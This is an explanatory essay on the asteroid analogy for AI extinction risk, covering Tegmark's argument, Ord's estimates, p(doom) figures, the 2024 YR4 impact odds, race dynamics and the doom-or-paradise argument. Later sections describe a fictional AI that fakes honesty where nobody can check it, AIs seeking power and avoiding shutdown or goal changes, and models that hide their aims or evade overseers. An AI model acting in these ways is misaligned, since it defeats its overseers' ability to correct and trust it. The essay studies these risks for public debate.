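# The asteroid analogy for AI risk, and the claim that advanced AI ends in doom or paradise

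## What the asteroid comparison says

The asteroid analogy compares the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence to a large asteroid on course for Earth. People who fear AI use it to convey how great they think the danger is and how strange they find everyone else's calm. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023) developed it at length in TIME magazine, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He asked readers to suppose that astronomers had found a large inbound asteroid, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He wrote that one would expect an all-out effort to deflect it. He then cited a survey in which, on his reading, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He complained that the most influential responses so far had been denial, mockery and resignation.

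Tegmark's title comes from *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and "asteroid denial". The film satirized climate policy, but Tegmark thought it fitted AI even better. Most of his essay is a list of common replies to AI worries, each reworded as a remark about the asteroid: there isn't one, it won't hit for a long time, mentioning it distracts from more pressing problems, it is too valuable to deflect. Much of the essay's persuasive force comes from this format. Hardly anyone would say such things about an asteroid that astronomers were tracking, so a person who says them about AI looks foolish before any argument about AI has started.

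Tegmark does give arguments, though, and his conclusion depends on them. The asteroid stands for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. He expects it to follow soon after AI that can do most human intellectual work, because that work includes designing AI, so each generation of machines could build a better one with fewer and fewer people involved. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. The danger Tegmark sees is competence combined with the wrong goals. Humans wiped out the West African black rhino because they had other uses for its horn and habitat, not because they hated rhinos. This danger is why alignment matters. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people want or ought to want. Tegmark says he is one of the researchers working on it, and he wrote that they had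 no trustworthy plan.

Tegmark's conclusions are milder than his imagery. He wanted people to talk openly about superintelligence, and he wanted a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then the strongest public model, so that safety standards could catch up. He wanted all companies to pause together because, he said, none could do it alone. He did not want humanity to give up on the technology. If superintelligence is aligned, he wrote, it might end disease and poverty and let humanity flourish for billions of years across much of the cosmos. An asteroid has no comparable upside, but Tegmark kept using the comparison. When TIME asked him in September 2023 which work of science fiction best represented the likely future of AI, he again named *Don't Look Up*.

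### Before and after Tegmark

Writers on extinction had been comparing AI with asteroids for years, for different purposes. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed machine intelligence among the technologies that might determine whether humanity has a future. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, argued that one can use statistics to assign an asteroid strike a small annual probability, but that nobody can do this for AI. By about 2013 the comparison was appearing in headlines, such as Gizmodo's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid*, which pointed readers to a magazine story about futurists who thought the answer was yes.

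Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the asteroid comparison more narrowly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, published in October 2019. He was answering a quip by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell asked whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start work if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit in 2069. The right time to start depends on when the problem arrives and how long the solution takes, and nobody knows in advance how long the solution will take. This is probably the most defensible use of the comparison, because it relies only on the problem being serious, some way off, and of unknown difficulty to fix in time.

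In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, meaning human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk* defines the term similarly. Ord put the chance at one in a million for asteroids and comets together and one in ten for unaligned AI, which makes the AI risk a hundred thousand times larger by his estimates.

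Ord explains both numbers in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He bases his estimate for natural hazards in general on how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The true risk must therefore be far lower, and Ord puts the ceiling below one in 2,000 per century. For asteroids, there is also direct evidence. Astronomers know of four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, roughly the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. They think they have found them all, and none will hit Earth this century.

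No track record exists for machines smarter than people, so Ord estimated the risk from AI by multiplying two judgements. He thought there was about a 50% chance that humanity would create something more intelligent than itself within the century, and a 20% chance that, if it did, it would not stay in control of its own future. Together these give a 10% risk. He called his estimates subjective and accurate only to an order of magnitude, and he did not expect readers to feel compelled to accept them. The AI estimate is a hundred thousand times the asteroid estimate, which leaves plenty of room for error, but it is based on one person's careful judgement, while the asteroid estimate is based on telescope observations.

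Ord made two points in that interview that slightly complicate Tegmark's story. While writing the book, he was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. A rock ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre across, and is that much harder to push. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the hypothetical mission that Tegmark expects humanity to launch. Ord also dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when it becomes unavoidable. With an asteroid, that is the last day on which a deflection programme could still have succeeded, which might come long before impact.

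The economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) also opened *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk* with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, then criticized Ord. The headline, which he may not have written, describes the column poorly. Acemoglu argued that Ord ranks futures "lexicographically", meaning that existential risk comes first and other considerations only break ties. He wrote that this ranking would oblige us to enslave most of humankind for several centuries if doing so greatly reduced the chance of extinction, and he rejected that conclusion. He also thought superintelligence unlikely any time soon, and wanted the public to attend to lost jobs, surveillance and misinformation instead.

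By September 2026 the argument had reached people who had never heard of Ord or Tegmark. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and posted that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people then discovered that AI researchers routinely trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability a person gives that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The figures in circulation ran from 10% to well above 20%. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objected that the numbers were irrelevant. He thought the AI industry had imposed the whole story, and that the public had let people in the industry set the terms of debate because they built the machines. His objection would also apply to the start of Tegmark's thought experiment, where AI researchers take the place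 of the astronomers. But whom to trust is a separate question from whether the machines are dangerous, and would be even if every AI company had the worst of motives.

### Three claims in one picture

Accepting the asteroid analogy in full means accepting three claims: that something decisive is coming, that its outcome will be extreme, and that ordinary concerns should yield to it. These feel like one claim because they nearly are one for a real extinction-sized asteroid, but a person can accept any of them about AI and doubt the others.

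The asteroid comparison treats the arrival of advanced AI as decisive. But people can expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, without expecting doom or paradise, since the industrial revolution brought neither. The comparison also treats the arrival as certain. Tegmark's astronomers have already found their asteroid, whereas Ord in 2020 gave only even odds that machines would outthink humanity this century. Those most worried about AI have since moved a long way toward expecting it soon. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Acemoglu's forecast, made eighteen months before ChatGPT, has held up less well than the rest of his column.

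The claim that the outcome must be extreme is a further step, and people who take it expect different outcomes. Bensinger and colleagues think the expected outcome is extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Tegmark expects either a catastrophe or a golden age, depending on alignment. His version is the one that has spread. Sasha Mudd's 2026 essay *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, for example, presents humanity as facing two incompatible visions, a Silicon Valley utopia and a disaster beyond comprehension.

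Most of the dispute is over the comparison's claim about priorities. Acemoglu's slavery example is aimed at this claim, and it would have the same force if superintelligence were due next year. But it works only against someone who gives preventing extinction absolute priority. A person can think the risk is very large without doing that, just as a parent can put their child's life above nearly everything and still refuse to commit murder for it. Acemoglu's other argument, that AI is already doing harm and so deserves attention for that first, is weaker. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to a similar article by Acemoglu, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that climate change already makes hurricanes worse, yet nobody concludes from this that famine in 2100 is not worth worrying about. Tegmark makes much the same argument, and adds that he would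 like more work on bias, surveillance and unemployment. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the site of the research group fast.ai, takes the more moderate position that extreme risks belong in the conversation about AI but should not dominate it.

The claim about priorities applies to individuals as well as to governments and newspapers. Some people call the personal version the asteroid mindset, which means living as one would if an asteroid were on its way and putting other concerns second. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the case of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Immediately afterwards, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He feared extinction, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics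 he enjoyed, so the asteroid mindset only partly explains his decision.

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, admits that for some time he avoided reading about extinction risk in case it left him with duties he didn't want. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He also explains the arithmetic behind Tsimerman's appeal to other mathematicians: if their work cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is a strong reason for some mathematicians to work on the problem. But it doesn't settle how much else any particular mathematician should give up, and Gowers, who remains very unsure how large the risk is, doesn't claim otherwise.

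### Two futures with the same average

A probability distribution is bimodal when it has two separate peaks and little between them. Tegmark's view of superintelligence has roughly this shape, and an example shows why the shape matters. Suppose the value of the future is scored from 0, where humanity has died out, to 100, the best future it could reach. A gamble with a 20% chance of 0 and an 80% chance of 100 has an average score of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80, the same as a safe world where the future is certain to score 80.

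Yet a person who wanted to help would do different things in each. In the gamble, every future in which humanity survives is already perfect, so making those futures fairer or freer would add nothing. The person could help only by reducing the risk of extinction, and each percentage point taken off that risk would add one point to the average. In the safe world there is no extinction risk to reduce, so the missing 20 points can come only from improving laws, values, or whatever else is holding the future down at 80.

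Ord gave humanity an 80% chance of surviving the transition in charge of its future, but his estimate leaves open how good the surviving futures would be. If *p* is the chance of survival and *V* is the average score of the futures in which humanity survives, the overall average is *p* × *V*. If *p* is 0.8 and *V* is only 50, the average is 40. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 50, while leaving the risk unchanged and making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80.

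A literal asteroid also produces two peaks, but the better one is just the world carrying on. Suppose that world would score 30 (an invented figure, like the others). An asteroid with a 20% chance of ending it lowers the average to 24, so anyone would want to prevent it. The AI gamble carries the same 20% chance of death but averages 80, so someone who went by averages alone would prefer it to the world carrying on. They would still have reason to delay it if the time went into improving the odds. A pause that raised the chance of survival from 80% to 90% would add ten points, minus whatever was lost by waiting.

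## Where AI resembles an asteroid and where it does not

Tegmark's imaginary astronomers gave their asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Astronomers have never reported a comparable risk from a real asteroid. The highest chance of impact NASA has recorded for an asteroid of 60 metres or more is 3.1%, which applied to 2024 YR4 for about a day in February 2025.

### How astronomers get their odds

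Asteroids follow the laws of gravity closely, so most of the doubt about where one will be in ten years comes from small errors in measuring where it is now. *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (JPL, 2021) explains how astronomers calculate the chance of an impact. They fit the most likely orbit to telescope measurements of the asteroid's position in the sky. Since every measurement is slightly off, many neighbouring orbits fit almost as well, and together these make up the uncertainty region. A computer then projects the orbits in this region forward in time. The chance of impact is the share of them that hit Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more.

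When the chance of impact is tiny, random sampling rarely finds an orbit that hits Earth. So NASA's current software, Sentry-II, scatters thousands of random points through the cloud of possible orbits and moves them towards nearby orbits that do hit. Davide Farnocchia, one of its developers, compares this to throwing tiny magnets into a haystack to find the needles. The method can detect impact probabilities as low as a few in ten million.

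A survey telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth and begun to fade. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reconstructed what happened next from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. Three centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy, soon found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Such a figure normally shrinks as observations come in, but this one grew for seven weeks. NASA's estimates ran as follows:

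| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| A few days later | 0.004% |

*Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 8 March the centres formally excluded a 2032 impact with Earth.

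Astronomers had expected the climb, although it looked like a series of bad discoveries. ESA (2025) explained on its blog that as the uncertainty region shrinks, Earth fills a larger fraction of it. To illustrate with invented lengths, suppose the region is a thin strip a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If new observations cut the strip to 400,000 km and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3.2%. If they cut it to 200,000 km and Earth lies beyond the end, the chance drops to zero. The asteroid's path does not change in either case.

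After Earth was safe, the asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Anyone with a calculator can roughly reproduce that number from the figures in de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. Along one axis of the chart on which astronomers plot close approaches, the best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 km from Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon only if it crossed between 257,870 and 260,500 km, a window 2,630 km wide. The middle of the window is 0.43 standard deviations from the best estimate, so the chance is roughly the width of the window times the height of the bell curve there:

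2,630 × e^(−0.43²/2) / (23,000 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.042

In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again. It was the faintest near-Earth object anyone had detected up to then. The new estimate was 280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km. The nearest edge of the window is therefore 28 standard deviations away, which rules out a collision with the Moon.

People outside NASA could check the 3.1% too. On the same day, ESA got 2.8% and the Italian centre 2.3%, each by its own methods. Astronomers also forecast how the figure would change. In mid-January, Farnocchia gave it a 70% chance of passing 1%, which it did. In slides from early February, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), he expected it to end up below 0.1%, with a worst case above 20%. He also gave a base rate of about one impact in 5,000 years for asteroids of this size. If one in a hundred 1% warnings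 is followed by an impact, a 1% warning should come about once in 50 years. If such warnings came every month, astronomers would know that something was wrong with their calculations.

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how much to worry about an asteroid. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with its energy. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, meaning at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localized destruction. Only Apophis, a much larger asteroid, has ever ranked higher, at level 4 for a few days in 2004. Under rules agreed years earlier, the International Asteroid Warning Network had to notify the United Nations once the chance passed 1%, which it had never done before outside an exercise.

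### What stands behind a p(doom)

Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers can for an asteroid impact. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People also disagree about what counts as "doom". Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his early work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but he has also said that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess from gut feeling.

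Coxon's resignation made these guesses front-page news. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026, as he was leaving the industry, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

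Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but he said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

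Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing theory is hard to believe, because Coxon had just given up his career in AI and "we do not yet have a plan" is unlikely to reassure investors. A better reason to discount Hubinger's figure somewhat is that people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to go into alignment research. The head of an alignment team will therefore probably have a higher estimate than an equally well-informed person who chose other work.

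His figure was not unusual, though. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, also calls every such number a wild guess, but he thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

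On the day 2024 YR4's impact odds peaked, the highest of the three centres' estimates was about 1.3 times the lowest. Hinton's lower figure for AI amounts to odds of 1 to 9, and Yampolskiy's amounts to odds of 9,999 to 1, which are about 90,000 times as high.

So the asteroid comparison makes p(doom) seem more precise than it is, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. Suppose someone thinks that either Hinton's 10% is right or the true figure is 0.1% (an invented number for a sceptic). To get their own estimate below 1%, the level at which astronomers notify the United Nations, they would have to give Hinton less than a one in eleven chance of being right, which takes a lot of confidence in a field where everyone is guessing. The comparison holds to the extent that a person who would want action on a 1% chance of a large asteroid impact can't dismiss AI risk just because the estimates are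 imprecise.

If Hubinger's figure described an asteroid, the asteroid would rank at level 7 on the Torino scale, for a chance of 1% or more of a global catastrophe this century. JPL's page on *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* says that such a threat warrants international planning, "especially to determine urgently and conclusively whether or not a collision will occur". Countries could plan together for AI too, but nobody knows what observation would show whether a catastrophe will occur.

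Everyone agrees on what a new measurement of an asteroid means, and the asteroid moves the same way whether or not anyone is watching it. A well-behaved AI model is harder to interpret. One researcher may take its good behavior as evidence that alignment is going well, while another may reply that a model able to hide its aims would behave just as well. Today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but most of the worry is about superintelligence, which nobody can examine yet.

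Waiting for better data was sensible in the case of the asteroid 2024 YR4, and it worked. In February 2025, the asteroid met the guidelines for planning a space mission against it. The space agencies' planning group put off the decision until about the end of April, because by then it would have much better data and would have lost little time. Waiting is a worse plan for AI if the only decisive data come from building advanced AI.

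### An asteroid that people are building

Richard Binzel, who invented the Torino scale, said of the asteroid 2024 YR4 that "Nature already has settled the question" and that people just didn't know the answer yet (Felton, 2025, *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*). AI is different because the outcome depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make, so anyone who gives a p(doom) is also forecasting those decisions.

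Ord's estimate combines the chance that humanity builds something smarter than itself with the chance that it then loses control. A halt would reduce the first, and better alignment research would reduce the second. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, addressed only the second. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. This is compatible with a low p(doom), even though it sounds gloomier than Hubinger's forecast, if Christiano thinks people will do the alignment work first or not build superintelligence at all.

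The main objection to the asteroid analogy is that it hides the human decisions behind AI. Asteroids arrive by themselves, so someone who hears AI compared to one may conclude that it is coming whatever anybody does, and that people can only brace for it or hope that engineers find a solution. This is convenient for AI companies, because it presents them as working to prevent a disaster when they are also building the technology that could cause it. The analogy also leaves out responsibility, since nobody has to answer for an asteroid. A company that thinks it may be exposing eight billion people to a one-in-ten chance of death owes them a very good explanation.

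Tegmark clearly did not think AI was inevitable, since he was asking companies to pause. But the analogy still has some merit here, because a race can look like an outside event to the people in it. Coxon said that researchers inside the companies see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Stanciuc calls this a trap, because anyone who stops alone hands the lead to whoever is least worried.

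Suppose five companies are racing to build superintelligence, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if any of them succeeds. If one drops out, the chance stays at 10%, or perhaps rises to 11% if that company was the most careful. If all five stop for good, it falls to zero. But no single company can choose that, so to each of them the 10% looks like a fact about the world, as an asteroid's orbit does. It looks even more that way to a nurse or a schoolteacher, who has no say in what any of the companies does.

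This argument justifies less than it seems to. All five companies can use it, but at most one of them can be the most careful. Each company is also part of the reason the other four feel they have to hurry, so any company that blames the race is partly responsible for it. Without dropping out, a company can offer to stop if the others will, and it can support a law that binds all of them. By the week of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was preparing a briefing for other senators.

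The asteroid analogy is fairly accurate about how little one employee or firm may be able to change alone, but misleading about what the companies could do together or what governments could make them do. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree on nearly all the facts, but one of them left and the other stayed.

### Moving a rock and stopping a race

NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The goal was to shorten Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by 73 seconds, according to Science News Explores' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids’ orbit around the sun*. The crash shortened it by about 30 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing DART Mission Changed a Space Rock’s Orbit Around the Sun*.

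In March 2026 researchers reported that DART had also slowed the pair's motion around the Sun, by ten micrometres per second. Simple multiplication gives a displacement of about three kilometres in ten years, which is tiny next to Earth's radius of 6,400 km. But the displacement keeps growing, so a push made decades early can be much gentler than a late one. In November 2026 the Hera spacecraft got the first close look at the damage and found a crater the size of a sports stadium, extending across the whole width of the asteroid (Lea 2026, *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid*).

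Halting AI development would require much more cooperation than DART did. NASA could carry out DART without a rival's permission or participation, and without asking anyone to give anything up. Astronomers could see from Dimorphos's new orbit that the mission had worked, and a change of government will not undo the result. A halt would require every serious developer, including those in countries that distrust each other, to hold back for as long as the danger lasted. Each would want proof that the others were complying, and a single country that ignored the halt could ruin it. Investors are pressing the leading companies to build fast, and rivals in China are building powerful models of their own, some of them free for anyone to use.

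Halting AI development is technically easier than deflecting an asteroid. Ord found that no proposed method would deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction, while any AI company could switch off a training run at once. The difficulty is entirely in getting everyone to stop.

Planetary defence also depends on cooperation more than DART suggests. For 2024 YR4, at least 63 observatories and other facilities published more than 500 observations. The three computing centres compared their results in January and agreed to cross the 1% threshold for impact probability at the same time, despite small differences in their numbers. The effort lacked the Arecibo radar telescope in Puerto Rico, which had collapsed in 2020. The radar astronomer Lance Benner told Borzych that observations from Arecibo would probably have allowed the asteroid to be taken off the risk list early on.

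The easiest part of this for AI policy to copy is the rule, agreed in advance, about who must warn whom and when. The trigger would have to be something people can test, such as whether a model can evade its overseers or copy itself to other computers. A 1% p(doom) would not work, because people would never agree on when it had passed 1%. Even with a testable trigger, cooperation would be harder than it was for the astronomers tracking 2024 YR4, because people stand to make money from AI and nobody did from the asteroid.

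### The comet worth trillions

An ordinary asteroid offers nothing to the people it threatens. The film *Don't Look Up* fits AI better, partly because its comet contains minerals worth trillions of dollars. A technology billionaire discovers them after a mission to deflect the comet has taken off, and the president calls the mission back. The billionaire's company then tries to break the comet into pieces it can mine, using drones that nobody has properly tested, but the drones fail and the comet hits Earth.

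The film has a prize, a private company that wants it, an unproven safety method and a government too close to the company. All of these have counterparts in worries about AI. But the audience knows from the start that the scientists are right, and the minerals are obviously not worth the risk when a workable plan to deflect the comet exists. The end of disease and poverty that Tegmark hopes for would be much harder to turn down. Someone with a fatal illness can object to a long delay without being greedy or foolish. Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

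The film's comparison is also too favorable to the AI industry. Its comet is coming whether or not anyone wants the minerals, so the mining company is at least trying to deal with a danger that already exists. With superintelligence, the danger exists because people are pursuing its benefits. A pause would also sacrifice less than deflecting the comet. Deflection would lose the minerals for good, whereas the benefits of AI would still be available after a pause, though not to people who had died in the meantime.

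False alarms about AI do more harm than false alarms about asteroids, because AI has benefits. 2024 YR4 turned out to be harmless, and the alarm used some telescope time and many people's free time. A false alarm about AI that led to a ten-year halt could mean losing ten years of medical progress. A halt might still be right, but anyone who wants one has to say what would be lost, which Tegmark's astronomers never have to do.

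### Aliens, revolvers and aircraft

Another analogy compares advanced AI to an alien civilization that has announced it will reach Earth in a few decades. Unlike an asteroid, aliens have goals. They might be friendly, or they might lie about their intentions until they had landed. This analogy fits the worry that AI could be competent but have the wrong goals much better than the asteroid does, and it allows for a good outcome. But nobody on Earth is building the aliens, so it makes AI look just as inevitable as the asteroid analogy does. It also implies that AI's character is already fixed, when developers are at least trying to shape it.

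Russian roulette adds a person who chooses to pull the trigger. It is the closest of these analogies to Coxon's charge of gambling with people's lives, provided that the gun points at everyone and the player wins a large prize for each empty chamber. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, which happens to fall within Hinton's range. Roulette can also be repeated, and a player who spins the cylinder before each of four rounds has about a 48% chance of surviving them all ((5/6)^4). If each new generation of AI carried a fresh risk, even a small one, the total risk would soon become large.

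AI risk probably doesn't work like Russian roulette, where each round carries an independent chance of death. It may depend mostly on one unknown, such as whether present alignment methods would work on a superintelligence at all. If so, surviving the early rounds with weaker models is little evidence that we would survive the round with a superintelligence. Nobody can work out the odds for AI either, as a roulette player can by counting the chambers.

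The unsafe aircraft is probably the best of the three for arguing about what AI companies owe the public. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Because the danger is in the next generation, a passenger might reasonably stay on today's flight, just as a person worried about superintelligence might go on using a chatbot. The aircraft also has a manufacturer and a benefit, since people want to fly. And people already accept that the manufacturer has to show a plane is safe before it carries passengers, rather than passengers having to prove that it will crash.

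An airline passenger can refuse to board, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Engineers can also use aviation's long record of accidents to estimate how often planes fail and learn how to prevent crashes. An AI company could learn from small accidents in the same way, but not from one that killed everyone.

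## Why superintelligence might lead to one of two extremes

A plane crash leaves the rest of the world much as it was. People who expect either doom or paradise from superintelligence think it would leave almost nothing as it was, whichever way it went. Their argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence would have enough power to decide humanity's future. This needs AI to go well past human ability, and it needs that ability to bring control over factories, weapons and governments.
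2. If its goals missed even part of what people value, it would remove most of what matters. This needs great intelligence to be compatible with bad goals, and it needs a near miss to be almost as bad as a wide one.
3. If its goals were right, the same power would end disease, poverty and perhaps ageing. This needs more thinking to be what those problems lack.
4. Whichever happened first would be very hard to reverse. This needs something to stop people from changing course afterwards.

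A person can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance (0.8^4). The steps probably aren't independent, since anyone convinced that superintelligence would be very powerful will find it easier to believe that its effects would last. But the whole argument can't be more likely to hold than its least likely step.

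### Power to decide the future

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first claims that AI won't stop at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and played better than any human after three days, without seeing any human games. They add that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can also give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be.

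Dario Amodei is much more hopeful than MIRI, but he expects something similar. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields and running as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

It is harder to show that a country of geniuses would end up in charge. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing against itself inside a computer. An AI trying to run the world would have to build things, wait for experiments to finish and get people to cooperate. Even people who expect a very fast takeover allow for some of these obstacles. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes 300,000 copies of an AI researcher thinking at 50 times human speed. Together they can do as much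 thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up research only about fiftyfold, because their experiments need scarce computing power. That is still about a year of progress every week.

Many experts reject this step of the argument. They expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, but they also expect countries to remain sovereign, the economy to keep its basic structure and humanity to survive. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this view the "replacement doctrine". The label comes from opponents of the view, who work for ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that warn about superintelligence.

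Recent progress has made the replacement doctrine harder to defend where it relies on AI improving slowly. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that coding agents had improved faster over the previous few months than it had expected. But AI can write code without waiting on physical processes, so this is only weak evidence that AI could take control of the physical world.

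### Goals that miss one thing

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, as a chess program improves, it gets better at winning but no more likely to question whether winning is worthwhile. The thesis implies only that a highly intelligent AI with terrible goals is possible. Developers might still produce good goals every time, so anyone making the argument also has to give a reason to think they won't.

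Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Agent-4, the AI in their fictional scenario, is trained mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of its training rewards honesty, but where nobody can check its answers, a claim that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. Agent-4 comes to treat honesty as a nuisance and is honest only when necessary.

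Wrong goals would matter less if an AI pursued them without affecting much else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It can prove more with more computers and none if it is switched off, so it has reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off. It also has reason to stop anyone from giving it a new goal. The same would be true if its goal were to make paperclips or win at chess.

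This reasoning depends on the AI caring about results far enough in the future for power to be useful. An AI that cared only about the next hour would gain little from conquering the world. The AI must also prefer seizing power to cooperating, and it might not if the attempt would probably fail and people would treat a cooperative AI well. So instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to seek power, but other reasons can outweigh it.

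In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who says that doom is certain. It is less reassuring about the risk itself, because if nobody can predict from first principles how an AI will behave, that also rules out predicting that it will behave well.

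Other experts accept that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but think its operators would keep control of it. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine", because it implies that whoever builds superintelligence first could rule everyone else. The result might be extreme but neither extinction nor paradise, and how good it was would depend on who ruled.

### A world without boredom

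Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile*, a blog post from January 2009, that a slight error in an AI's goals could be enough to ruin the future. He wrote that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". One of his examples is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over.

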